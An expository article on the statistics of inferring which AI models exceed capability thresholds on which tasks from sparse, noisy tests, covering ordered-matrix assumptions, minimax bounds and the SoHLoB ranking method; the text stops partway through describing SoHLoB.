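# Finding which AI models exceed which capability thresholds from few tests: what ordered-matrix models predict

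## Deciding which models can do which tasks from few measurements

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as repairing a fault in a program or answering an exam question, and scoring the results. A benchmark is a standard collection of such tasks. Evaluators usually report a model's average score on a benchmark, but for some purposes they need to know whether each model succeeds at each task often enough to count as capable. Testing this directly requires every model to attempt every task repeatedly, so evaluators would like to test a small fraction of the model-task pairs and infer the rest.

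Developers and governments care which models can do which tasks because a model that can, for example, break into companies' computer systems needs safeguards that a weaker model does not. Developers' safety frameworks also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. If testing misses such a capability, the model may reach the public before anyone knows what it can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) links this danger to testers' shortage of time and computing power.

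Statisticians had already studied this problem in tournaments and crowdsourcing. In a tournament, some players never meet, but a bettor wants to know who would probably win if they did. In crowdsourcing, each worker answers only some of an employer's questions, and the employer wants to send each question to someone likely to get it right. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (Graf, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2024) treats both as the task of finding which entries in a table of probabilities are large, from noisy and incomplete results. The same mathematics applies when the workers are AI models.

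Deciding which models can do which tasks is a different goal from that of most work on efficient AI evaluation. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on what it calls benchmark compression, which means running only part of an evaluation to approximate the full result, such as a score or a ranking. A method can recover a model's average very well and still be wrong about many individual tasks.

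### The success matrix

For n models and d tasks, the success matrix M has one row per model and one column per task. Its entry M(i, j) is the probability that model i succeeds at task j on one attempt. The entries are probabilities because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, comes close to such a table. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes a leaderboard of 101 agents that had each attempted each of 89 tasks five times. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools and act in steps. Each cell holds a fraction such as 3/5, which is only an estimate of the true value M(i, j).

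A row's average doesn't show how much success rates vary between tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs. If every task had a success probability of 0.6, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2%. The agent must therefore almost always succeed on some tasks and do poorly on others.

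An entry has a value only once the evaluator has fixed the whole test procedure: the prompt, the tools, the budget, what counts as one attempt, and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the value.

- **Budget.** McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that a model could use. As McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase in budget added 0.3 points.
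- **Attempts and feedback.** The same experiments let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not.
- **Settings.** The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, between 58 and 66 on its index, depending on which of five effort settings it used.
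- **Scoring.** Under the original construction of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that even changing the test software can shift a benchmark score by more than 5 points, while repeat runs of an identical set-up differ by 1 to 3. A table that mixes procedures therefore doesn't correspond to a single M. Since a larger budget helps on some tasks and barely on others, changing the procedure can alter which tasks look hard as well as how high the scores are.

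### Threshold, tolerance and loss

The evaluator next chooses a threshold p, the success probability that counts as having the capability, and a tolerance h, a margin on either side of it. Following Graf and colleagues, each pair of a model and a task then has a correct label R*(i, j):

- 1 if M(i, j) ≥ p + h
- 0 if M(i, j) ≤ p − h
- no label if M(i, j) lies between the two.

Their printed definition also has p + h in the second condition. This is a misprint, because p + h would leave no unlabelled band and their later formulas use p − h. The level set consists of the pairs whose success probability is above p.

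With p = 0.5 and h = 0.15, a model has the capability if it succeeds at least 65% of the time and lacks it if it succeeds at most 35% of the time. In between, either answer is acceptable. The label depends on every choice in the test procedure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. For p = 0.2 and h = 0.1, that increase would change the correct label from 0 to 1, even though the model is the same.

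A method for this problem takes the test results and returns a guessed label, 0 or 1, for every pair, including pairs that nobody tested. Its loss is the number of wrong guesses outside the tolerance band:

L = number of pairs (i, j) with R*(i, j) equal to 0 or 1 and a guessed label that differs from R*(i, j).

This loss gives a missed capability the same weight as a false alarm. That is reasonable for an employer handing out questions, but an evaluator screening for dangerous capabilities would probably want to give misses more weight.

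### Noise and sampling effort

One attempt at a pass/fail task yields 1 or 0. This result equals the success probability M(i, j) plus noise with mean zero and variance M(i, j) × (1 − M(i, j)). The variance is largest, at 1/4, when the success probability is one half, so Graf and colleagues set their noise level σ² to 1/4 for pass/fail results.

A variance of 1/4 means a standard deviation of 50 percentage points for a single attempt. Benchmark averages vary far less because the noise largely cancels across hundreds of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs. An evaluator who needs labels for individual model-task pairs cannot rely on this cancellation.

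The sampling effort λ0 is the average number of attempts per pair, so the whole evaluation takes about λ0 × n × d attempts. Graf and colleagues assume that the evaluator picks a pair uniformly at random for each attempt. The number of attempts at each pair then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ0, so the chance that a pair gets no attempts is e^(−λ0), which is 37% at λ0 = 1, 61% at λ0 = 0.5 and 90% at λ0 = 0.1. Sampling is passive if the evaluator chooses all the pairs in advance, at random or otherwise, and adaptive if the evaluator chooses each pair based on earlier results.

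### The cost of testing each pair separately

If the evaluator assumes nothing about how models or tasks relate to one another, each model-task pair needs its own test. The obvious rule is to have the model attempt the task k times independently and label the pair 1 if the fraction of successes is at least p.

Take a pair whose true success probability is p − h or lower. The rule goes wrong only if the observed fraction exceeds its expected value by h or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expectation, puts the probability of that at no more than e^(−2kh²). The same bound holds for a pair at p + h or higher. To keep the chance of error below ε, it is enough that

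k ≥ ln(1/ε) / (2h²).

For h = 0.15 and ε = 1%, this is 4.605 / 0.045 = 102.3, so 103 attempts. The bound is conservative: for a threshold of 0.5, a normal approximation gives about 55. The number of attempts depends more strongly on h than on ε, since halving h quadruples it. The formula gives 410 attempts at h = 0.075 and about 23,000 at h = 0.01, which is why a tolerance is needed in practice.

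An error rate of 1% per model-task pair still allows an average of 20 wrong labels in a table of 20 models and 100 tasks. To get all 2,000 labels right with 99% confidence, an evaluator would need 272 attempts at each pair.

Current practice is far from these numbers. Terminal-Bench uses five attempts per task, as do McFadyen and colleagues. With five attempts, a model whose true success probability is 0.35 will succeed three or more times, and so pass a threshold of one half, about 24% of the time.

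The reason is largely money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the cost of running three frontier models once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each pass cost between $715 and $935, or under two dollars per attempt. At 103 attempts per task, each model would cost roughly $74,000 to $96,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the leaderboard's cost at about $320,000 with eight runs per cell. At the same price per run, 103 runs per cell would cost about $4.1 million.

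Time and access also limit testing, as well as money. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use.

### Filling in the table from an assumed order

To use fewer attempts, an evaluator has to treat a result for one model-task pair as evidence about another, which requires an assumption. One option is to assume a formula, as the US standards agency NIST did when it applied generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each test item, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Graf and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the models can be ordered from strongest to weakest and the tasks from easiest to hardest, with the same order holding throughout the table.

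In this made-up example with four models and five tasks, the evaluator already knows both orders and has thoroughly tested the four pairs in bold.

| | Task 1 (easiest) | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (strongest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | **0** |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | **1** | ? | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D (weakest) | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

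Model B passes task 3, so the stronger model A passes it too, and both pass the easier tasks 1 and 2. Model C fails task 2, so it also fails every harder task, and so does the weaker model D. Model D, the weakest, passes task 1, so every model passes it, and model A, the strongest, fails task 5, so every model fails it. These four tests determine 18 of the 20 labels with 412 attempts, compared with 2,060 for testing all 20 pairs. The two remaining labels are for models A and B on task 4. If model B passes, so does model A, but if model B fails, model A has to be tested too.

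A tested value inside the tolerance band does not make the inferred labels wrong. If model B's true success probability on task 3 is 0.55 and the test returns a 1, every other pair labeled 1 because of this result has a probability of at least 0.55, so none of them should have been a 0. A real testing error is worse because it can make every label inferred from it wrong.

The larger risk is that the order itself is wrong. Suppose model D's developer trained it specially for the kind of work in task 5, and it succeeds on that task 80% of the time. The table has a 0 in that cell, so the loss goes up by one. The evaluator would not learn of the error from the results, having had no reason to test the weakest model on a task that the strongest one had failed. Models A and D are then a crossing pair. A passes task 3 and fails task 5, while D fails task 3 and passes task 5, so no ranking of the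 two models fits both tasks.

The example is also easier than the problem Graf and colleagues study, because it gives the orders. In their problem, the evaluator knows only that some order exists and must work it out from the same scattered results.

### The minimax rate

Statisticians compare methods by their worst case, which is the largest expected loss a method can have on any matrix the assumptions allow. The best method by this standard has the smallest worst-case loss, and that loss is called the minimax risk. The minimax rate describes how this risk changes with the size of the matrix, the sampling effort and the tolerance, leaving out constant factors. It is a guarantee for the hardest matrix, so a method may do much better on a real one. Because the rate omits constants, an evaluator cannot use it to calculate exactly how many attempts to run.

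In the worst case without any order, results elsewhere in the table give no information about an untested pair. This happens if a coin toss sets each entry of the matrix to p + h for heads or p − h for tails. Any method then mislabels half of the untested pairs on average. Since a share e^(−λ0) of the pairs has no attempts, the expected loss is at least ½ × e^(−λ0) × n × d, which is about 303 wrong labels for 1,000 pairs and a sampling effort of 0.5. At a fixed sampling effort, this loss grows with the number of pairs. Graf and colleagues proved that when both models and tasks can be ordered, the guaranteed loss grows only with the longer side of the table, up to logarithmic factors.

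## What it means for models and tasks to be ordered

The table of models A to D relied on one order for the models and another for the tasks. Statisticians have given "ordered" several precise meanings, some much stricter than others. A stricter assumption lets an evaluator infer more from each test, but real models are less likely to satisfy it.

### One number for each player

The strictest models of tournaments give each player a single number for strength and turn strengths into probabilities with a formula. If player i has strength w_i, the probability that player i beats player k is

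M(i, k) = F(w_i − w_k).

Here F is a function that never decreases and satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that the two players' chances add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses F(t) = e^t / (1 + e^t), so a player whose strength is 1 higher than the opponent's wins 73% of the time. The Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal distribution.

The Rasch model does the same for exams. Person i has ability θ_i, task j has difficulty b_j, and the probability of success is

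M(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − b_j))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the task as the opponent. For 20 models and 100 tasks, 120 numbers then determine all 2,000 probabilities.

These formulas rule out many patterns of preference. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example about cars. Suppose buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more often than they prefer car 3 to car 4. Then w_1 − w_2 is greater than w_3 − w_4. Adding w_2 − w_3 to both sides gives w_1 − w_3 greater than w_2 − w_4, so buyers must prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as often as they prefer car 2 to car 4.

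Buyers who care about two things can break this rule. In the example, the four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers always take the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise comfort decides, with some randomness. Each cell gives the probability that a buyer prefers the car in the row to the car in the column:

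| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Car 2 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Car 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| Car 4 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4 (6/8 versus 5/8), but car 1 beats car 3 less often than car 2 beats car 4 (7/8 versus 8/8). No choice of F and strengths can produce this table. Shah and colleagues proved that such tables exist for any number of items, four or more, and that the average squared error of even the best-fitting formula stays above a fixed constant.

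Shah and colleagues cite several earlier experimental studies in which real choices did not fit the formulas. In one from 1997, Ballinger and Wilcox found every formula they tried "soundly rejected by our data", though a looser ordering condition usually held.

The cars have a clear order, since no entry in the table is smaller than the one below it. Fuel economy and comfort both influence buyers, but they rank the cars the same way. So there can be an order even when there are several underlying factors, which matters later for published benchmark scores.

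### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is the looser condition that survived those tests. It keeps the order and drops the formula. A tournament satisfies SST if the players have a ranking such that, whenever player i ranks above player j,

M(i, k) ≥ M(j, k) for every opponent k.

Every Bradley–Terry table satisfies SST, because if w_i ≥ w_j, then w_i − w_k ≥ w_j − w_k for every k, and since F never decreases, F(w_i − w_k) ≥ F(w_j − w_k). The converse is false, because the car table satisfies SST but fits no formula of this kind.

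Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) comes from the psychology of choice. Chatterjee first analysed how well one can estimate a table of win probabilities assuming only SST. Shah and colleagues then found the best achievable error, which is almost as small as under the old formulas.

In a tournament, ordering the rows also orders the columns. Player k's chance of beating player i is 1 − M(i, k), so a player who does better against everyone is also a harder opponent for everyone.

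SST allows ties. In *Feeling the Bern*, Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) call groups of interchangeable items "indifference sets"; expensive cars might be one such set to a frugal buyer. With ties, more than one ranking is correct, and it doesn't matter which one a method finds.

### Double order and row order

In a table of models and tasks, the rows and columns are different kinds of thing, so an order of the models does not imply an order of the tasks. Double order assumes both. It requires that, after sorting the models from strongest to weakest and the tasks from easiest to hardest,

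M(i, j) ≥ M(i+1, j) and M(i, j) ≥ M(i, j+1)

throughout the table. This is what Graf and colleagues assume, under the name "bi-isotonic". Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations*, studied how to estimate such tables when the statistician knows neither order. Every SST table is doubly ordered if its columns run from the weakest opponent to the strongest. Every Rasch table is too, since success becomes less likely as difficulty rises.

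Crowdsourcing researchers arrived at this kind of model by relaxing the Dawid–Skene model, which in its simplest version assumes that each worker has the same chance of being right on every question. In *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) replaced that assumption with an ordering assumption and found that this increased statistical error only slightly.

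Row order, or the isotonic model, keeps only the inequality between models:

M(i, j) ≥ M(i+1, j) for every task j.

One task may now be easier than another for some AI models and harder for others. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) describes row order as the most general statistical model in which the experts, here the AI models, have an unambiguous ranking. Row order means that, of any two AI models, one does at least as well as the other on every task. If it fails, there are two AI models that each beat the other on some task.

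### Weak transitivity

Tournament researchers have also studied looser conditions than SST. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if player i beats player j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity is stricter than the weak condition but looser than SST. Under the same premises, it requires M(i, k) to be at least as large as the smaller of M(i, j) and M(j, k).

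Even weak transitivity can fail when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of voters rank candidates 1, 2 and 3 in that order, 40% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 20% rank them 3, 1, 2. Candidate 1 then beats candidate 2 with 60% of the vote, candidate 2 beats candidate 3 with 80%, and candidate 3 beats candidate 1 with 60%.

When weak transitivity holds, it gives the evaluator a complete pattern only at the threshold p = 0.5, because after sorting, each player beats everyone lower down at least half the time. It may not help at all at p = 0.75. Shah and colleagues constructed tournaments that satisfy even the moderate condition, but in which at least an eighth of the entries can take any value between 0.5 and 1, regardless of the others. Results elsewhere in such a table do not show whether one of these entries is above 0.75. In the worst case, the average error in estimating the table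 does not shrink as the number of players grows.

The assumptions are related as follows:

| Assumption | Requirement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (tournaments) | One strength per player, and a fixed formula | |
| Rasch (tests) | One ability per model, one difficulty per task, and a fixed formula | |
| SST (tournaments) | A better player does at least as well against every opponent | Bradley–Terry |
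| Double order | One order of the models for all tasks, and one order of the tasks for all models | Rasch, or SST |
| Row order | One order of the models for all tasks | Double order |
| Weak transitivity (tournaments) | "Wins at least half the time" never runs in a circle | SST |

### The same distinction in test theory

Exam designers have long made the same assumptions. In item response theory, the statistical theory of tests, each question has a curve that shows how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. In the Rasch model, these curves have the same shape and differ only in horizontal position. They therefore never cross, which means that if one question is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone.

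The two-parameter logistic model gives each question its own slope a_j as well:

M(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

The slope measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak. As long as all slopes are positive, a higher ability means a better chance on every question, so row order holds. Unequal slopes make the curves cross, which breaks the order of the tasks. Take task X with slope 2 and difficulty 0, and task Y with slope 0.5 and difficulty −0.5:

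| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (ability 2) | 98.2% | 77.7% |
| Weak model (ability −2) | 1.8% | 32.1% |

The strong model does better on both tasks. But task X is easier than task Y for the strong model and much harder than task Y for the weak model. Task Y might be an ambiguous multiple-choice question, which weak models can get right by guessing and strong models sometimes get wrong.

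Which task counts as harder also depends on the threshold. At p = 0.3, both models pass task Y and only the strong one passes task X. At p = 0.8, the strong model passes task X and neither model passes task Y.

The psychometrician Robert Mokken separated the two assumptions without a formula for the curves. His monotone homogeneity model requires that a single ability explains the results, that answers to different questions are independent for people of equal ability, and that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) describes this model for a table of examinees and questions, and traces the condition that success never becomes less likely with ability to Meredith in 1965 and Mokken in 1971. Mokken's double monotonicity model adds that the curves do not cross. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification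 Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) uses the terms "invariant person ordering" and "invariant item ordering", which correspond to row order and the additional order of the tasks.

Some tests appear to satisfy both conditions. Myszkowski (2020), in *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, examined 499 students' answers to 12 visual puzzles arranged by difficulty. Success rose with ability on essentially every puzzle. The coefficient for how consistently the puzzles were ordered was 0.475, above the usual minimum of 0.3. Myszkowski suggests that an examiner might therefore stop the test after a student fails one or several puzzles. This would shorten the test in the same way that skipping tasks harder than one a model has failed shortens an AI evaluation.

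Other instruments order the people but hardly order the questions. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure* covers 6,450 older people in China who answered six questions about psychological distress. Every question met the condition for ordering people, but the coefficient for the order of the questions was only 0.09. *The Slovak Revised Dyadic Adjustment Scale* reports a question-order coefficient of 0.31 for a 14-question survey about relationships, and describes some violations of question order as common in psychological scales. Both questionnaires measure feelings and opinions rather than success at tasks, so they illustrate the difference between ordering people and ordering questions but don't show how often it arises in AI benchmarks.

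The usual check on the people also tests for something weaker than row order. Myszkowski grouped students by their score on all but one puzzle, with about 100 in each group, and looked at whether higher-scoring groups did better on the remaining puzzle. Even if they did, two individual students could still have opposite strengths. An evaluator with 20 models, some trained for special purposes, needs the order to hold for individual models.

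### Why the pass/fail table is a staircase

The level set has a simple form under row order alone, without double order. Suppose the models are numbered from 1 (strongest) to n. If model i passes task j, then M(i, j) is at least p. Every stronger model has at least as high a success probability on task j, so it passes too. The models that pass task j are therefore the top k_j models in the ranking, for some k_j between 0 and n.

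If we sort the tasks from largest k_j to smallest, the tasks that model i passes are the leftmost ones, because it passes exactly those with k_j at least i. The passes then fill the top left of the table and the fails fill the rest, with a staircase-shaped boundary between them. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, use this fact when they reduce an isotonic table to two values and rearrange it into a doubly ordered one.

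The proof treats each column separately, so row order still guarantees a staircase when each task has its own threshold. For example, an evaluator could require 80% success before relying on a model for routine programming, but count a model as capable of a dangerous task at 10% success.

It allows the arrangement of tasks to differ between thresholds. In the two-parameter example, task Y comes first at p = 0.3 and task X comes first at p = 0.8. Under double order, one arrangement works for all thresholds if each threshold applies to the whole table.

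The staircase rules out nearly all ways of labeling a table. With 20 models and 100 tasks, there are 2^2000 ways, or about 10^602. If the evaluator knows the order of the models, each task can be labeled in only 21 ways, since anywhere from 0 to 20 models may pass it. That leaves 21^100 ways to label the table, or about 10^132. If the models are ordered but the evaluator doesn't know the order, there are at most about 10^151. If the evaluator knows the order of both the models and the tasks, only about 3 × 10^22 remain.

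When the orders are unknown, row order and double order allow the same pass/fail tables, because every staircase of ones and zeros is doubly ordered.

### Crossing pairs

A single crossing pair refutes row order because neither model can rank above the other. Models A and D are such a pair on tasks 3 and 5 in the earlier example.

The converse holds for the pass/fail table. If it has no crossing pairs, then for any two models, one passes every task the other passes. Sorting the models by how many tasks they pass, and the tasks by how many models pass them, therefore produces a staircase.

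The underlying probabilities can violate row order even when the pass/fail labels don't. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time on a first task and 20% on a second, while another succeeds 80% and 30% of the time. Neither is better on both tasks. But at a threshold of 0.5, both pass the first task and fail the second, so inferring their labels from an order causes no errors. The violation matters only if the thresholds separate the models on both tasks, as 0.85 for the first and 0.25 for the second would.

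A crossing pair in the results may also occur by chance. Suppose two identical models each succeed half the time on two tasks, and the evaluator labels each model's result on each task by the majority of five attempts. Each of the four labels is then equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Two of the 16 possible combinations are crossing pairs, so the evaluator would see opposite strengths in identical models one time in eight. A crossing pair counts against the order only if the evaluator has measured all four entries well.

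A wrong answer key can also break the order, because stronger models may score lower on a question when they answer it correctly. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes a way to find such questions. For each pair of questions, it fits the curve that best relates results on one to results on the other, allowing only curves that always rise or always fall. The curves for a question with a wrong key tend to fall, while those between other questions rise. An evaluator who finds such a question should correct the key before concluding that the models and tasks can't be ordered.

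### Why the level-set theorem assumes double order

Row order alone already gives a staircase, but Graf and colleagues assume double order because the observations are noisy. With less than one attempt per model-task pair, no single entry contains enough evidence for a label, so their method has to average over many entries.

Comparing two models does not require ordering the tasks. Under row order, the better model has at least as high a success probability on every task, so its average over any set of tasks is also at least as high. Pilliat and colleagues rank the models this way, using weighted averages over tasks.

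Labelling the entries is harder. In their last step, Graf and colleagues sort the table by the estimated orders of models and tasks and cut it into rectangular blocks. They average the results in each block and label the whole block 1 if the average is at least p. Under double order, the values in a block lie between those at two opposite corners, so if both corners are on the same side of the threshold, every entry in the block has the same correct label. This averaging can therefore cause mistakes only in blocks that the staircase's boundary crosses.

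If we assume only row order, tasks with the same average success rate may have quite different patterns of success across models. Suppose there are ten models, a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1. On half the tasks, every model succeeds 60% of the time. On the other half, the top six models always succeed and the bottom four never do. Row order holds, and every task has an average success rate of 60%.

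Now suppose a simple method sorts the tasks by overall success rate and averages neighbouring ones. It cannot separate the two kinds of task, so each average includes both. For the bottom four models, the average is about 30%, so the method labels every task a fail. Even with unlimited data, it is wrong on half the tasks for four of the ten models, which is a fifth of the whole table.

A cleverer method could compare the tasks using only the bottom four models, but the top six would give the opposite order, so the method would need to work out separate task orders for different groups of models. The guarantee from Graf and colleagues does not cover tables like this, or the two-parameter tables above, although their level sets are perfect staircases.

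An evaluator who trusts only the order of the models can still pool results from neighbouring models on the same task. But with 20 models and a sampling effort of 0.5, each task has only about ten results to pool, no matter how many tasks the benchmark contains. Ten pass/fail results are rarely enough to locate the cutoff in a ranking of 20 models.

### Experts with different fields

Carpentier and Verzelen raise an objection to all of these ordering assumptions, which is that in practice different experts have different fields of expertise. They note that other researchers have weakened the assumptions to allow for this, but they reply that the ranking of experts then becomes ambiguous. They also say they study ordered models partly because the models are mathematically elegant.

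Which of two models scores higher on a benchmark can depend on the mix of tasks its designers chose. Suppose model E succeeds on 90% of programming tasks and 50% of biology tasks, and model F on 60% and 80%. On a benchmark that is four-fifths programming and one-fifth biology, E leads by 82% to 64%. If the proportions are reversed, F leads by 76% to 58%.

Test theorists defend their version of the assumption in a similar way. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, consider a test with one mathematics question and one reading question. If the chance of a correct answer may rise and fall freely along the ability scale, a single scale can fit all four combinations of right and wrong answers perfectly, but a position on it no longer means anything because it combines two unrelated skills. They conclude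 that the chance of a correct answer should always rise with ability.

*Microstate Response Model* (2026) proposes imposing this condition on the test as a whole rather than on each question, on the grounds that examiners usually measure ability with whole tests. That may be enough for reporting a score, but it would not give an evaluator a staircase, which depends on the order holding for each task.

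Carpentier and Verzelen's reply is convincing if the aim is to rank experts, but an evaluator looking for a level set does not need a ranking. Model E either can or cannot do a given biology task, even if nobody can say whether E is better than F overall. The order is useful to the evaluator only for inferring untested labels, and it has to hold for the models being evaluated.

An intermediate assumption is that each field has its own order. Model E could then rank above model F in programming and below it in biology. But programming results would no longer be evidence about biology, so the evaluator would have to find the order of the models again in each field, with only that field's share of the attempts.

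## What theory guarantees when measurements are scattered at random

Even if double order holds, an evaluator needs to know how many labels they can expect to get right from a given number of attempts. Graf and colleagues solved this for the simplest way of testing, pairing models with tasks at random. They proved a limit that no method can beat and constructed an algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of it in reasonable computing time.

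### Random sampling

The evaluator has a budget of about λ0 × n × d attempts, each on a randomly chosen pair. The theorems allow any independent noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². This includes pass/fail results, for which σ² = 1/4.

Graf and colleagues also assume that the total number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution centred on the budget. Real evaluators know how many tests they ran, but this assumption simplifies the proofs by making the numbers of attempts at different pairs independent. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier*, make the same assumption and note that results also hold for a fixed number of attempts, with only the constants changing.

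The running example in this section is a table of 84 models and 133 tasks, close in size to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, with 11,172 model-task pairs. The threshold is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.1, and there is one attempt per pair on average. Under random sampling, about 4,110 pairs get no attempts, another 4,110 get one, 2,055 get two, and about 900 get three or more.

### The lower bound

The lower bound says that, for every method, there is a doubly ordered matrix on which the expected loss is at least

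c′ × min(σ² × max(n, d) / (λ0h²), n × d).

The constant c′ is positive and does not depend on the table, the sampling effort or the tolerance. The printed theorem omits c′ from the second term, n × d, but the proof has it in front of both terms. The printed version cannot be right, because an evaluator who tosses a coin for every pair mislabels at most half the table on average.

The theorem requires λ0h² ≤ cσ², for another constant c, which means that each pair's own attempts must be too few to determine its label. The proof uses c = 0.16, which allows up to four attempts per pair in the running example. The tolerance h must also be smaller than both p and 1 − p, so that p + h and p − h are valid probabilities.

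To prove the bound, Graf and colleagues construct a family of tables that are hard to tell apart. In each table, every model has success probability p − h on all but a few tasks. On those few, half of the models have p + h and the other half p − h. Even an evaluator who knows which tasks these are must still find out which models belong to the stronger half. If the number of such tasks is a small multiple of σ²/(λ0h²), any method puts a fixed share of the models in the wrong half because the results contain too little information. Each of these models gets wrong labels on the tasks that separate the halves, so the total number of wrong labels is of order n × σ²/(λ0h²). Exchanging models and tasks gives the same expression with d in place of n, and the larger of the two is the bound.

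### Where the rate comes from

The quantity σ²/(λ0h²) is roughly the number of tasks on which two models must differ before anyone can tell which is better. Suppose that one model has success probability p + h on m tasks, another has p − h on them, and the two are equal on all other tasks. Each makes about λ0m attempts at the m tasks. The stronger model then has 2hλ0m more successes on average, while the noise in this difference has a standard deviation of about σ√(2λ0m). The difference is larger than the noise when

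m > σ² / (2λ0h²).

In the running example, σ²/(λ0h²) is 25. If two models differ on 25 tasks and attempt each once, the stronger averages 15 successes and the weaker 10. The weaker model does at least as well as the stronger about 10% of the time. If they differ on only six tasks, that happens a third of the time.

An estimated order will therefore often swap models that differ on fewer than about 25 tasks. Each swapped model can get up to about 25 wrong labels, so errors in the order of the models add about n × σ²/(λ0h²) wrong labels, and errors in the order of the tasks add about d × σ²/(λ0h²). The formula uses the maximum of these two terms because their sum is at most twice the larger one.

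Dividing the rate by n × d gives the share of wrong labels:

σ² / (λ0h² × min(n, d)).

This share depends on the shorter side of the table. If an evaluator with 20 models doubles the number of tasks and keeps the same number of attempts per pair, the total number of attempts doubles but the share stays the same. To reduce the share without more attempts per pair, the evaluator needs more models that fit the same order.

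### The upper bound

Graf and colleagues also prove that their method has an expected loss of at most

c × max(σ², 1) × log^(7/2)(nd) × max(n, d) / (λ0h²)

on every doubly ordered matrix, for any threshold and tolerance. The sampling effort must be at most log(nd), which is 9.3 attempts per pair in the running example. They say that a variant of the method could handle larger efforts.

Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by the logarithmic factor and by the term max(σ², 1), which for pass/fail results replaces σ² = 1/4 with 1. Mao and colleagues explain that a similar term appears in their own bound because some entries are missing even when there is no noise. Statisticians call a method with such a guarantee minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.

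The method runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Up to logarithmic factors, ordering the models and tasks takes nd(n + d) steps, or about 2.4 million in the running example. The evaluator can also compute one pair of orders for many thresholds and tolerances. With m of them, the bound on the errors in the orders rises only by a factor that depends on log m.

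### How SoHLoB orders the models

Ordering models by their total number of successes is imprecise because tasks on which two models do not differ add noise to the comparison without adding information, as Graf (2025) explains in *Permutation Estimation for Crowdsourcing*. Take the two models above that differ on 25 tasks, and suppose that both succeed 40% of the time on the other 108. Their totals over all 133 tasks still differ by five on average, but the standard deviation of the difference rises from 3.5 to 8. The weaker model then does at least as well as the stronger one 29% of the time, up from 10%.

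SoHLoB, the algorithm of Graf and colleagues, compares models only on tasks that are likely to separate them. It first splits the attempts at random into separate samples, 24 in the running example, and uses three new samples in each round. It needs new samples because choosing tasks on which one model seemed to do better, and then comparing the models on the same results, would overestimate the difference.

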